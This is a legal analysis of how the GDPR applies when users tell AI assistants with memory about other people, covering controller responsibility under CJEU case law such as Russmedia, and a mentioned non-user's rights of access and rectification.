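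Van Mil and Quintais draw on the CJEU's 2019 Fashion ID judgment, which concerned a website with another company's plug-in. The website's operator was jointly responsible for collecting and transmitting visitors' data through the plug-in, but not for what the other company did with the data afterwards. Van Mil and Quintais think Alice is still arguably exempt, because everything stays within her private setting. She would probably lose the exemption if Bob had the assistant post his musical tastes on a public Instagram account.

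Anna has more influence than Alice because she chose what to write about Ben, whereas Bob spoke for himself. By the same reasoning, Anna could be a joint controller for entering the claims into the chat. It would be harder to hold her responsible for the memory note, since assistants often write such notes without being asked.

For a private chat, this dispute has little practical effect, because the exemption takes Anna's processing outside the GDPR even if she would otherwise be a controller. But if she is a joint controller and not exempt, Ben can send his requests to her directly, whatever the provider's terms say. She could also have to pay for all of the damage and then claim back the provider's share. Ben might need these rights if he is innocent, but if he is violent, he could use them to demand a copy of everything Anna had said about him. The legal scholar Silvia De Conca, whom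 van Mil and Quintais cite, objects to making smart speaker owners joint controllers because they have so little real power over the processing.

### When only the user can read the memory

Suppose Anna uses an assistant whose model and memory are both on her laptop. The note about Ben is in a file there, and the company that developed the software never receives it. Anna is probably exempt, and the company does not itself store or retrieve anything.

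Ben could argue that the developer is a joint controller anyway. In the Jehovah's Witnesses case, the CJEU held that an organisation can be a joint controller without having access to the data or giving written instructions. The religious community could be responsible for the preachers' notes because it had organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching. The developer arguably has more influence over the note about Ben, since it designs the software and so determines what is saved, how notes are worded and when they are retrieved.

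But the CJEU was describing someone who influences the processing "for his own purposes". The community wanted the preaching to succeed. A company that sells Anna a program and gets no data back has no comparable interest in a note about Ben, and looks more like the maker of a word processor. Ben's argument is stronger if the company collects usage data or uses the memory to sell Anna other services. Neither the four judgments nor Recital 18 settles the point. The recital covers controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing, but it doesn't make every toolmaker a controller or processor.

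Encrypted memory is different because the provider keeps the file on its servers but only Anna's devices have the key. A provider that just stores the file for Anna looks like a processor. Van de Sloot points out that such a processor has duties towards a controller who does not exist, because the only candidate, Anna, is exempt. If Ben wrote to the provider, it might have no duty to answer him, and it could not search the file for his name. Partly for this reason, Van de Sloot suggests removing the recital's reference to those who provide the means for processing. This would make the law tidier, but Ben could no longer rely on its clearest statement that Anna's exemption does not extend to the provider.

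Encryption keeps the provider out completely only if the model runs on Anna's own device or on hardware that even its operator cannot look into. Otherwise, the provider's servers must decrypt the note whenever the model uses it in an answer. A provider that does this is doing more than storing a locked file, so Ben has a stronger argument that it is responsible.

How much this gap matters depends on what effects a private note can have. Local memory benefits both Anna and Ben, since no company's reviewers read the claim and no company can train a model on it. If Ben was violent, Anna also has a record that he cannot request from a provider. But private use can still cause harm, since a model on a laptop could give the kind of advice James Gates alleges his wife received.

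Van de Sloot has a similar concern about a man who makes a pornographic deepfake of his ex-girlfriend. The GDPR does not cover making or keeping the video, and by the time he distributes it, the damage may be impossible to undo. One option would be to abolish the exemption and impose lighter duties on people who process small amounts of non-sensitive data. But data protection authorities are already short of staff, and enforcing the change would require officials to examine what people write at home. Regulating the design of memory software would be less intrusive than imposing rules on users like Anna.

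### Would cookie rules help?

Zhang and Zhu propose that the EU could treat local AI memory like cookies. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires the user's consent before anyone stores or reads information on a device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. Regulators have confirmed that the rule is not limited to cookies.

They argue that local memory easily meets the conditions because it is information that software stores on the user's phone or computer and retrieves later. Like cookies, it can also be used to recognise users and personalise a service. The argument is most convincing where a company can reach the memory over a network. If a program on Anna's laptop reads a file and sends nothing out, it is less obvious that anyone but Anna has gained access to the file.

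Even if Zhang and Zhu are right, the rule protects the user of the device. The company would need Anna's consent to store the note, but not Ben's, even if the whole note was about him. If Anna had explicitly asked for an assistant with memory, the exception might remove the need for her consent too. Article 5(3) gives Ben no right to see, correct or delete the note.

Zhang and Zhu also worry that the extra burden could lead companies to keep memory in the cloud, even though local storage can be less intrusive for users. Cloud storage would help Ben in one way, because a company would hold the claim and he could write to it. The Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's proposal to simplify EU digital law, contains an exception for services that users explicitly request. Zhang and Zhu suggest a new recital that would extend this exception to AI memory. That would make local memory easier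 to offer, but Ben would still have no company to ask about the note on Anna's laptop.

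## Is the provider responsible for claims its users supply?

If Anna has a personal account and the assistant's memory is stored on the provider's servers, the provider is almost certainly responsible for what it does with her claims about Ben. The answer is less simple if her employer supplies the assistant, or if nothing in the claim identifies Ben.

### Who decides what happens to a claim?

Under the GDPR, a controller is whoever "determines the purposes and means" of processing, alone or with others. *X v Russmedia Digital SRL, Inform Media Press SRL* (2025), a CJEU judgment about a false advertisement, restates that a company can be a controller if it influences the processing for its own purposes and so helps decide why and how it happens. It also restates that joint controllers don't have to make their decisions together.

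Anna decides to write about Ben and chooses the words. When the assistant answers her, it does what she asked, so a provider could most plausibly call itself her processor at this stage. But Anna never told the assistant to turn her message into a stored memory that "Ben is an alcoholic who stole from the user". The provider designed the software that selects a claim, rewords it and brings it back in October. Anna can switch memory off or delete what is stored, but she is choosing among options the provider gave her.

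OpenAI also largely decides how long the claim lasts, since it sets the retention periods and exceptions that apply after Anna deletes a chat. In setting these, it considers factors such as its own purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the risk of harm from unauthorised use.

OpenAI's European privacy policy lists seven purposes for using personal data. Six of them could affect Ben, but the seventh, communicating with the user, hardly affects him.

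| Purpose in OpenAI's policy | What it could mean for Ben | Whose purpose it mainly is |
|---|---|---|
| Provide, analyse and maintain the services | The model reads the claim to answer Anna, and OpenAI studies how people use the product | Anna's for the answer, OpenAI's for the analysis |
| Personalise the experience | Memory carries the claim into later chats | Both |
| Improve the services and do research | The chat becomes training material if Anna's settings allow it or she gives feedback | OpenAI's |
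| Identify contacts who use the services | If Anna connects her address book, OpenAI checks whether Ben has an account | Both |
| Prevent fraud, crime and misuse | OpenAI monitors the chat | OpenAI's |
| Comply with the law and protect rights and safety | OpenAI keeps the chat or discloses it to an authority | OpenAI's |

OpenAI relies on legitimate interests, including its own, for training and much of its safety work, so it can't easily claim that it is only following Anna's instructions. Several of these purposes still apply even if she turns training off.

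OpenAI's policy calls its Irish company the controller, but it addresses the user and covers "personal data relating to you". Read literally, it names a controller for Anna's data but not for Ben's. That would be odd, because one sentence can be about both of them, and OpenAI makes the same decisions about the whole sentence. If OpenAI were only a processor and Anna were exempt, the sentence would have no controller. Recital 18, which says the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing, would then have very little effect.

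### What the ChatGPT taskforce said

The EDPB set up a taskforce to help national authorities coordinate their investigations of ChatGPT. *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024), which gives its interim findings, describes the authorities as investigating OpenAI "as controller". That was the starting point of the investigations, and the taskforce did not examine whether OpenAI was the controller for each feature. ChatGPT's memory had launched only a month before the report.

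The taskforce did reject using terms and conditions to make users responsible. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* quotes the taskforce's position that GDPR compliance "should not be transferred to data subjects", and the law firm William Fry places this point under the GDPR's principle of fairness.

The taskforce reasons that a provider should expect personal data in chats. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes its example, in which a user's input becomes part of the model and reaches anyone who asks a certain question. In that case, the taskforce says, OpenAI "remains responsible" and should not argue that it had prohibited such input. OpenAI had told the authorities how it planned to deal with these issues, but the taskforce had not yet examined the plans.

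The example is about training, so it doesn't directly cover a note that only Anna's assistant uses. The taskforce was also thinking mainly of people who type in data about themselves. But its reason applies at least as well to Ben, since a provider can foresee that people will write about their former partners, and Ben never saw the terms and conditions that Anna accepted.

Later guidance has neither changed this position nor made it binding. According to a February 2026 update to BABL AI's *EDPB Taskforce Report Highlights GDPR Compliance Issues for ChatGPT*, no new binding guidance had replaced the taskforce's conclusions. The strongest support for this position is the CJEU's ruling in Russmedia that a marketplace cannot escape responsibility as a controller on the ground that a user wrote the content.

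### The Russmedia judgment

On 1 August 2018, an anonymous user posted an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian online marketplace. It falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her phone number and photographs of her used without her consent. Russmedia, which owned the site, removed the advertisement less than an hour after she contacted it. By then, other websites had copied the advertisement, and those copies stayed online.

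A court in Cluj awarded her €7,000. A second court reversed the decision because it considered Russmedia a mere host, and the Court of Appeal then asked the CJEU how the GDPR and the rules on hosting interact. The CJEU's Grand Chamber, which hears its more important cases, answered on 2 December 2025.

All sides accepted that the anonymous user was a controller. Russmedia had not written the advertisement and did not know it was false, but the CJEU held that Russmedia was a joint controller of the publication. The public could see the advertisement only because of the marketplace, and Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial purposes. Its terms of use supported this conclusion because they allowed Russmedia to copy, modify and translate users' content, pass it to partners and remove it without a valid reason.

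Russmedia also helped to decide the means of processing the data. According to the CJEU, a marketplace does this when it decides who sees advertisements, how long they stay up, how they look and which headings they appear under. By accepting anonymous posts, Russmedia had made it easier to publish the woman's data without her consent. It didn't share the user's wish to harm her, but this made no difference because it had its own reason for making advertisements accessible.

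The CJEU then held that the false advertisement contained data concerning the woman's sex life, which Article 9 protects. The court reads the special categories broadly, including even facts that someone could only deduce, and held that data do not lose this protection by being "untrue and harmful".

Ben can therefore deny that he has a drinking problem and still insist on the stricter rules for health data. The ruling concerns sex life, but nothing in its reasoning suggests that false claims about health deserve less protection. Article 9 does not cover the accusation of theft, because crime is not among its categories.

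Before publication, a marketplace operator must identify advertisements that contain special category data and verify whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can show that the person described gave explicit consent or that another exception in Article 9 applies. The operator and the advertiser, as controllers, must both also be able to show that the data are accurate.

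The operator must also take suitable measures to stop other sites from copying such advertisements, but a copy elsewhere does not by itself prove that the measures were inadequate. The CJEU left it to the Romanian court to check what Russmedia had done.

Russmedia's best defence was the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. Under its hosting rule, a company isn't liable for content its users store with it if it doesn't know the content is illegal, or removes it quickly after finding out. Russmedia's removal of the content within an hour fits this rule well. But the directive excludes questions that EU data protection law covers, so the CJEU held that the hosting rule could not reduce Russmedia's duties under the GDPR. The directive also bans general monitoring obligations, but in the court's view the required checks are not general monitoring.

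Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, points out that the CJEU did not explain this last statement. An operator arguably has to scan every advertisement to find the sensitive ones. Woods also notes that the Digital Services Act, which replaced the hosting rule, does not repeat the exclusion the court relied on. The act instead applies without prejudice to the GDPR, and it is unclear whether the CJEU would read this wording differently.

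### Is an assistant like a marketplace?

Lawyers disagree about how many other services the judgment covers. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) struggles to think of any platform for user content that would not be a controller. Reed Smith, another firm, finds it unclear how much the judgment depended on Russmedia's unusually broad terms, and suggests that platforms with narrower terms might not be covered. A LexBlog commentary likewise says that the terms and the design of the marketplace appear to have been decisive. Woods thinks that any one of the factors the CJEU listed may be enough on its own.

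This disagreement matters less for an assistant with memory. Russmedia arranged and displayed what a user had written, whereas an assistant writes its own version, which in Anna's case is harsher than the original. The assistant also decides when the claim is relevant again and uses it to produce advice. If a company has decisive influence when it chooses the headings and duration of an advertisement, it surely also does when its assistant writes a note about Ben and chooses when to use it.

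The hosting rule also fits poorly because it protects the storage of information that a user provides, such as Anna's message, but not a note that a model wrote about it. After Russmedia, the immunity would not protect the provider from its GDPR duties anyway, though it could still matter for other claims, such as defamation.

The comparison with Russmedia is much weaker on publication. The CJEU required checks in advance mainly because any internet user could read and copy the advertisement, and the woman might never manage to remove it everywhere. Those risks are largely absent if only Anna's assistant uses the note. The GDPR also bases the precautions a controller must take on the risks of the particular processing, so a provider can be a controller, as Russmedia was, without having to make the same checks.

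Those checks would make a bad rule if they were applied literally to private chats. The provider would have to notice that Anna was writing about someone's drinking, verify that she was not that person, and refuse to continue without his explicit consent or another exception. People could not ask how to care for a father with dementia until he had consented, which he might no longer be able to do. A woman leaving a violent partner would need his permission to mention that he drinks.

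A narrower duty is more plausible. The CJEU based the checks partly on Article 25, which requires controllers to build data protection into a service from the start. It held that the duty applies where an operator knows, or ought to know, that users are likely to post sensitive data. Assistant providers almost certainly know that users discuss other people's illnesses and affairs. Their assistants could still answer questions about these matters while keeping sensitive details about others out of memory unless there is a good reason to save them. Anthropic's default limits on what Claude remembers suggest that such a filter is feasible.

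Some features do publish what users write. OpenAI lets users share conversations, so if Anna posts a link to one on a public forum, strangers can read her claims about Ben on a page that OpenAI provides. The Russmedia judgment fits this case far better than it fits memory. It would also be more relevant if a model trained on Anna's chats repeated her accusation to other users, as in the taskforce's example.

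### When an employer provides the assistant

For content in business accounts, OpenAI's customer agreements apply instead of its European policy. The customer is normally the controller and OpenAI the processor.

Suppose Anna is Ben's manager and uses her company's ChatGPT account to draft his performance review. The employer chose the tool and is using it to manage staff, so Ben should send his request to the employer. This is easier for him in one respect, because he knows who his employer is. Administrators of a business account may also be able to open Anna's chats and look for his name.

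The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has examined these arrangements in more detail in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*. The consultation paper looks separately at each use of the data and considers who has real influence over it, whatever the contract calls the parties. It sets out "emerging thinking" and is not binding. The Russmedia judgment does not bind UK courts either, but they may take account of it, according to Woods.

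If a company builds a model and offers it directly to consumers as a chatbot, the ICO considers that company the controller for much of the processing. This supports the conclusion about Anna's personal account. The ICO's example of a fairly clear case where the customer is in control is a law firm that uses a language model to summarise documents, since the firm has decided the purpose itself.

Many business customers have less control than their contracts suggest. With a closed model, they usually can't examine the training data or change the design choices that shape the model's behaviour. The ICO says these customers should either get enough information from the developer to make proper decisions or recognise that the developer controls part of the processing. It believes that many companies that call themselves controller and processor are really joint controllers.

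A company's role can also change when its purpose for using the data changes. In one of the ICO's scenarios, a developer runs a customised model for a business and wants to train its own later models on what people type into the customised one. The developer may not do this as a processor. The business would first have to agree to transfer the data, and the developer would then be a separate controller for the training. So Ben's employer could be the right company to ask about the review, while OpenAI would be responsible for any training it did for its own benefit.

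People sometimes use personal accounts for work and work accounts for private matters. If Anna writes the review in her personal account, OpenAI is probably a controller for storing and reusing the text, and the employer may be a controller for using it to manage Ben. If she asks about her former partner in the company account, the employer would probably be responsible for storing the chat because it chose the tool and controls the account, even though it had no interest in the question. Neither the ICO's scenarios nor Russmedia covers this second case.

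A smaller company might also offer a relationship-advice app that runs on OpenAI's model. That company would normally be the controller, so Ben would have to know which app Anna used before he could write to the right company.

### Is "my ex" enough to identify Ben?

A provider has duties to Ben only if the claim is personal data about him. Suppose Anna never names him in the March chat, and the note says "User's ex is an alcoholic".

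A person can be identifiable without being named. In *OC v Commission* (2024), the CJEU considered a press release in which the EU's anti-fraud office accused an unnamed Greek scientist of fraud. The release mentioned her gender, her nationality, the size of her grant and the fact that her father worked at the same university. The court held that these details made her identifiable, since people in her field could recognise her without much effort. Journalists could also find her by going through about 70 funded projects on a public website. She did not have to prove that any particular colleague had recognised her.

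The EU's General Court later ordered the European Commission to pay her €50,000, and Greek courts have cleared her of the accusations (Wahl, 2025, *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release*). Her case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR.

The press release was public, but the note about Ben is in one account. *EDPS v SRB*, which the CJEU decided on 4 September 2025, is closer to the question of whether the company holding the note can identify him. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for comments. It passed 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte, according to Chiara (2025), *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*.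 Each comment had a code in place of a name, and only the SRB could link the codes to people.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, argued that coded data are always personal data as long as someone has the key. The CJEU disagreed, holding that the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could not undo the coding or identify the writers in another way, such as by comparing the comments with other information. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key. The SRB should therefore have told people about Deloitte when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

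With an ordinary account, OpenAI's position is much more like the SRB's than Deloitte's. It has Anna's name and email address, her other chats and perhaps her contacts. The October chat names Ben and mentions their old flat. Combining these details takes little effort, and memory is designed to bring together related information from different chats.

OpenAI could reply that its staff have no reason to investigate who Anna's ex is and that internal rules forbid it. Under the CJEU's test, a way of identifying someone does not count if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. An internal rule is weaker than a legal ban. The court also required that Deloitte be unable to lift the protective measures, whereas a company can usually change its own rules.

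Sometimes the provider could not identify Ben. Someone might use an assistant without an account and write that an ex drinks, but nothing else that would help identify the ex. The CJEU accepts that a company cannot have duties that depend on identifying a person it has no way to identify. A claim can also be personal data for one company and not for another. If Google disconnects a chat from Anna's account before an outside reviewer reads it, the reviewer may have no way to identify him from "my ex drinks".

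Ben could also rely on *EDPS v SRB*, where the CJEU repeated that impersonal data can become personal when a controller makes them available to someone who can identify the person. They are then personal data for the recipient and, indirectly, for the controller. Anna knows who her ex is, so the provider arguably gives her personal data about Ben whenever the note appears in an answer. The argument is untested, and a court might find it artificial because the information came from Anna.

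The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have weakened this argument. In the wording published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, information would not become personal for a company "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" could identify the person. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the new definition, and IAPP reported that a leaked draft from the member states had removed it. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which had supported the change, the proposal was on its way to the European Parliament by June 2026. Even under the Commission's wording, Ben would remain identifiable wherever Anna's other chats reveal who he is.

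## How can a non-user find out what is stored?

The GDPR gives Ben two ways to learn what Anna has told the assistant about him. Article 14 requires the provider to tell him without being asked, and Article 15 lets him ask. Both suit organisations that file records under the names of the people they describe, such as banks and hospitals. An assistant provider files chats under the user's account, so it can hold a lot about Ben with no practical way to find it by his name.

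### The duty to inform

Article 14 applies when a controller gets personal data from someone other than the data subject. The controller must tell the person who it is, why and on what legal ground it processes the data, and what rights the person has. According to Thomas Helbing's legal guide *Information to Be Provided Where Personal Data Have Not Been Obtained*, the notice must also include the categories of data and their source, which people don't need to be told when they supply the data themselves. For the note about Ben, the source is Anna. The recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14* allows more general information when the controller cannot give the origin because it used various sources, but Anna is the only source here.

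The controller must notify the person within a reasonable period, and within a month at most. It must do so sooner if it contacts the person or passes the data to someone else before then. A notice about Anna's March chat would be due in April. If an agent told Anna's landlord a week after the chat that Ben had stolen from her, and the provider was responsible for that message, the provider should notify Ben no later than the landlord was told.

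Providers could hardly notify everyone their users mention, and Article 14 has four exceptions. Two clearly don't help the provider, because Ben does not already have the information and no law expressly requires the provider to collect it. The confidentiality exception covers only professional secrecy under EU or national law, such as a doctor's, and a company's promise to keep chats private does not make them professional secrets. This exception could apply if Anna were Ben's therapist and used the assistant to write up their sessions.

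The last exception applies when informing the person is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. A provider often has no address for Ben and would have to collect more data about him to find one. A letter could also defeat the purpose of a confidential chat, and put Anna in danger if Ben is violent. Article 14 mentions archives, research and statistics as typical uses of this exception. *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2018), from the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, discourages controllers that process data for other purposes from relying on it routinely. But for ordinary chats, a regulator would probably accept the exception because informing everyone mentioned would take so much effort.

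A controller that uses it must still protect the person's interests, including by making the information public. A general privacy policy is therefore the minimum, and it helps Ben only if it covers people in his position. OpenAI's European policy describes the data that users provide but has no passage for the people they write about. Google's Gemini notice comes closer because it mentions that users supply data about others. Even from a perfect policy, Ben would learn only that someone may have mentioned him to an assistant.

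### Uploaded phone numbers

OpenAI (2026) has a help article for non-users about one feature, which lets users find people they know by connecting their phone's contacts. OpenAI says it receives phone numbers from the address book but no names or email addresses. It hashes each number, which means converting it into a code, and checks whether the code matches an existing account. It may then keep the code, linked to the user who uploaded the number, in case the number's owner signs up later. Its legal ground is legitimate interests.

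The article lists the rights to access, correct and erase data, but warns that a non-user's ability to exercise them "may be limited" because importing contacts takes "a matter of seconds". This reason is unconvincing because, even if the upload takes seconds, OpenAI stores the codes and checks them "on an ongoing basis".

An access request should be easy to answer here. If Ben gave OpenAI his number, the company could hash it in the same way and look for the resulting code. Deciding whether to tell him who uploaded it is harder. The Irish regulator's decision on WhatsApp also covers non-users' phone numbers.

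### Ben asks for his data

Suppose Ben suspects that Anna has been discussing him with ChatGPT and asks OpenAI for everything it holds about him. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023), he does not have to fill in a form, mention the GDPR or give a reason. The controller, here OpenAI, must answer within a month, which it can extend by two more if the request is complex, and the first copy is free.

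The right covers opinions and inferences as well as facts. In one of the EDPB's examples, a job applicant is entitled to the interviewer's notes, including subjective comments on the applicant's behaviour. By the same reasoning, Ben's request covers Anna's accusation, the memory note a model wrote about it, and any score the assistant gave him. The controller cannot leave something out on the grounds that it may be false. If Anna has deleted the chat but the provider still has a copy for safety reasons, the request covers that copy too.

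Before sending anything, the provider must confirm that the requester is Ben, which the EDPB calls authentication. He may have no account to log in to, so the provider might have to ask for other proof of identity, though no more than it needs. It must also work out which data are about him, which the EDPB calls identification. This is much harder, because a passport can confirm his name but can't show that he is the Ben Anna mentioned.

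The EDPB expects controllers to search all their systems, using search terms that reflect how the information is organised, such as a name or customer number. In a chat service, the customer is Anna, not her ex, Ben. A search of every account for "Ben" would return huge numbers of messages about other men with that name, and would miss any in which Anna wrote only "my ex". A person or a model would then have to read strangers' conversations to find the messages about him.

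The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) holds that a company can't refuse an access request just because of the effort involved, since the right of access has no general proportionality limit. *Responding to Data Subject Access Requests*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, argues that the Irish Data Protection Commission takes a more flexible view. The Commission's view matters for ChatGPT because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin.

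### Data the provider cannot link to Ben

Article 11 gives the provider a better argument. A controller that does not need to identify people for its own purposes does not have to collect or keep extra information just to answer their requests. If it can show that it cannot identify the requester's data, it can refuse access, but it has to consider any further details the requester offers.

The EDPB illustrates this with a man who asks for security camera footage of himself. The company that runs the cameras doesn't have to identify everyone who walks past, but it can probably find him if he names a day and time. In another example, an advertising company tracks web users through cookies. It cannot rely on Article 11 against a user who makes a request from the same device, because the cookie already links him to his profile.

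An assistant is more like the camera. To help Anna in October, the software has to link "Ben" to the man from the March chat, but it doesn't have to identify him. The note can still be personal data about him, because anyone looking at Anna's account could easily work out who he is. Someone who has only his name may never find her account.

But if Ben supplies Anna's name, her email address and the month they separated, the provider has to search only one account, and the assistant's own memory search may find the entries about him within seconds. Jane Doe could have made this kind of request, since she knew whose account it was and had seen some of the reports, but she asked a court for the chat logs instead. Someone who does not know who has been talking about him cannot narrow the search, although he most needs the right of access.

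### Why an index would make things worse

A provider could solve this problem by indexing everyone its users mention. Whenever Anna wrote about "Ben", "my ex" or "the man I lived with", software would identify him and add the statement to his file. If Ben later proved his identity, the provider could find everything stored about him at once.

It would also have a file on Ben even if he never asked. Claims by a former partner, a colleague and a neighbour, which are now stored in three separate accounts, would appear together under his name. Ben would get better access to the claims, but a hacker or a curious employee could also look him up, and the authorities could demand the whole file.

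Article 11 doesn't require providers to build such an index, which makes sense here. The provider could still run a narrower search without one. Ben could supply a rare full name, a phone number or an email address, and the provider could search once for exact matches and then discard the results. This would miss "my ex Ben", but it would find some of the claims that most clearly identify him. The provider would still have to decide what to tell him about Anna.

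### Anna's rights in the same text

Under Article 15(4), the right to a copy must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. The EDPB wants the controller to check first whether disclosure would harm someone in the particular case. If so, the controller should try to reduce the harm, for instance by blacking out names. It should decide whose rights prevail only if that fails.

Blacking out names works well in a file that mentions many people, but badly in a private accusation. Even if the provider removed every reference to Anna from "Ben is an alcoholic who stole from the user", Ben would still know that she was the user.

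But the provider may not have to hand over the whole chat. The CJEU's 2023 ruling in case C-487/21, quoted in Mondaq's *Some useful clarifications on right of access under GDPR*, entitles people to extracts or entire documents only if they need them to exercise their rights effectively. Even then, the controller must consider other people's rights. Ben could argue that he needs Anna's original sentence as well as the note, because her "fairly sure" shows that the note overstates what she said, but he doesn't need her account of how she felt after he moved out.

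If Ben was never violent, Anna's main interest is in keeping the conversation private. That interest matters because the EDPB includes the confidentiality of correspondence among the rights to consider. Data Protection Commission guidance, summarised in RDJ's *A Balancing Act* (2025), gives the example of counselling notes that also concern a spouse or former spouse. An organisation may refuse access to the notes if disclosure could adversely affect that other person.

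Opinions given at work get less protection. RDJ, another Irish law firm, points to an older case study in which the regulator expected managers to be able to defend their opinions of staff. If Anna used the assistant to draft Ben's performance review, he would have a better chance of seeing it than of seeing what she wrote about their breakup.

The risk to Anna is much greater if Ben was violent, and Irish refuges have already dealt with data requests from men accused of abuse. According to The Irish Times' *Abusers using data protection law to get details on victims* (2025), the charity Sonas accused Tusla, the state's child and family agency, of revealing to one such man that his wife and child were in a Sonas refuge. He had asked Tusla for its files on him. Sonas moved the family and refused the next request, which he sent to the charity itself. Sonas reported six other live cases. Tusla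 would not comment on individual cases.

The Data Protection Commission published its guidance after these reports. Arthur Cox's *Balancing GDPR data access rights against the rights of others* (2025) explains that there is now a general presumption that an organisation can restrict access where releasing another person's data is highly likely to cause that person significant harm. The organisation needs evidence of the likely harm and must record its reasons. Staff at a refuge know why a woman is there, but an assistant provider may have only Anna's chats as evidence.

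### When the answer itself reveals something

Withholding the text does not help Anna if Ben learns from the reply that it exists. The Data Protection Commission's *The DPC's handling of Subject Access Requests* (2025) notes that an organisation must first confirm whether it is processing the person's data. Sonas saw a similar danger in answering the commission. Its chief executive said that to "even entertain" releasing data would confirm that the charity was sheltering the woman and child.

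The rules on the source of the data create a similar problem. Article 15 entitles Ben to any available information about where the data came from, and the EDPB considers that Article 15(4) does not limit this part of the right. On a literal reading, the provider could withhold everything Anna wrote and still have to name her. If it refused, it would have to give Ben reasons specific to his case, and those could also identify her.

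Two judgments suggest that courts may be more flexible. In the CJEU's *Pankki S* (2023), a customer and former employee of a Finnish bank wanted to know which of its staff had looked at his data. The court held that he could learn when and why they had looked, but could have their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and the bank then had to take the employees' rights into account. Anna is a source, not an employee, but the court did consider other people's rights when deciding on information beyond the copy.

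The other case concerns a dossier on the Irish businessman Denis O'Brien. He asked the public relations firm Red Flag what it held about him and where the information came from, according to The Irish Times' *Denis O’Brien fails in High Court appeal against DPC dismissal* (2026). Red Flag gave him some data but withheld anything that would identify the client who ordered the dossier. Matheson's *Irish High Court clarifies DSAR exemptions under the GDPR* reports that the court accepted this under both Article 15(4) and an Irish exemption for legal claims. This case is the closer precedent for withholding Anna's name, although the decision is subject to appeal and her relationship with a chat provider differs from a client's with a firm that owes the client confidentiality.

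O'Brien already knew about the dossier, but Ben may not know whether Anna's account mentions him. The provider could protect Anna by sending the same noncommittal reply to everyone who asks about a named person's account, whether or not it finds anything. But that would make the right of access useless to Ben even if he is innocent, and it is doubtful that Article 15 allows it unless national law contains a suitable restriction.

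Asking the account holder is not always safe either. Anna could explain why disclosure would endanger her, but if Jane Doe had asked for her data, contacting her former boyfriend would have revealed her request to him.

The provider would also struggle to refuse a violent Ben's request because of his motives, since the EDPB generally regards motives as irrelevant. In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the CJEU allowed a controller to refuse even a first request if it was abusive. But the controller must prove the abusive intent, according to HSF Kramer's *When does a first DSAR become excessive*. A provider that knows Ben only from Anna's chats will seldom be able to do so. The EU's proposed GDPR amendments also address abusive requests.

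OpenAI's policy gives Ben a portal and an email address for his request, but does not explain how the company would handle a request about another person's chats. In *Fighting NYT user privacy invasion*, OpenAI opposes giving 20 million user conversations to The New York Times because of the risk to users' privacy, which suggests that it would also be reluctant to disclose chats to Ben. However, Ben has a stronger claim than the newspaper because he would be asking only for data about himself.

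If the provider refuses, Ben can complain to a data protection authority. RDJ expects the Data Protection Commission to ask for the organisation's record of how it weighed the two people's interests, which would let someone independent check the refusal without showing Ben the chat. Sonas did not trust even that arrangement, and its chief executive said he would go to prison before handing over information that identified the people in its care.

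## Can a non-user have a disputed claim corrected?

Suppose Ben learns that an assistant's memory contains the sentence "Ben is an alcoholic who stole from the user", and he says both parts are false. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Even if nobody complains, the controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for the purposes it uses them for. Ben can also demand a correction under Article 16, which gives him a right to rectification.

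Requesting a correction is easy, because the formalities and the one-month deadline are much the same as for an access request. According to the ICO, which applies the UK's version of the GDPR, the company must look at the data again even if it checked them when it first got them. Deciding what counts as inaccurate is harder, because the GDPR does not define the word. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 defines it as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact".

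### Three ways to store an accusation

What Ben can demand depends heavily on how the assistant has worded the note. Its memory could contain any of these sentences:

- "Ben stole money from the user."
- "In March, the user said she was fairly sure Ben had stolen money from her."
- "Ben is probably dishonest."

"Ben stole money" is false if he took nothing. "Anna said in March that Ben stole money" is still true if she said it, so it can accurately record a false accusation. "Ben is probably dishonest" is an inference, and perhaps one that Anna never made.

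All three are personal data about Ben under the CJEU's ruling in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked the accountants' institute for its data about him. The institute withheld his exam script, and the Irish regulator sided with the institute. The CJEU held that Nowak's answers and the examiner's opinions of them were both personal data about him.

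The court also said that whether data is accurate depends on the purpose of collecting it. A wrong answer in an exam is not inaccurate data, because the exam is supposed to reveal what the candidate doesn't know. But the data would be inaccurate if someone had mixed up two candidates' scripts, or if the comments did "not accurately record the examiner's evaluation". The case was about access under the 1995 directive, so these remarks are part of the court's reasoning, not its formal ruling. They should still apply, since the GDPR also ties accuracy to purpose.

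The remark about the examiner's evaluation gives Ben his best argument. The note states both the drinking and the theft more strongly than Anna did, so it does not accurately record her view. Ben can argue this without proving his innocence, and the provider can check it by comparing the note with the March chat. He could make a similar argument if the assistant had confused him with one of Anna's earlier boyfriends.

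Even if he wins on this ground, the accusation remains in a milder form. If Anna had written "Ben stole €400 from me" without expressing any doubt, the note would be much closer to her words.

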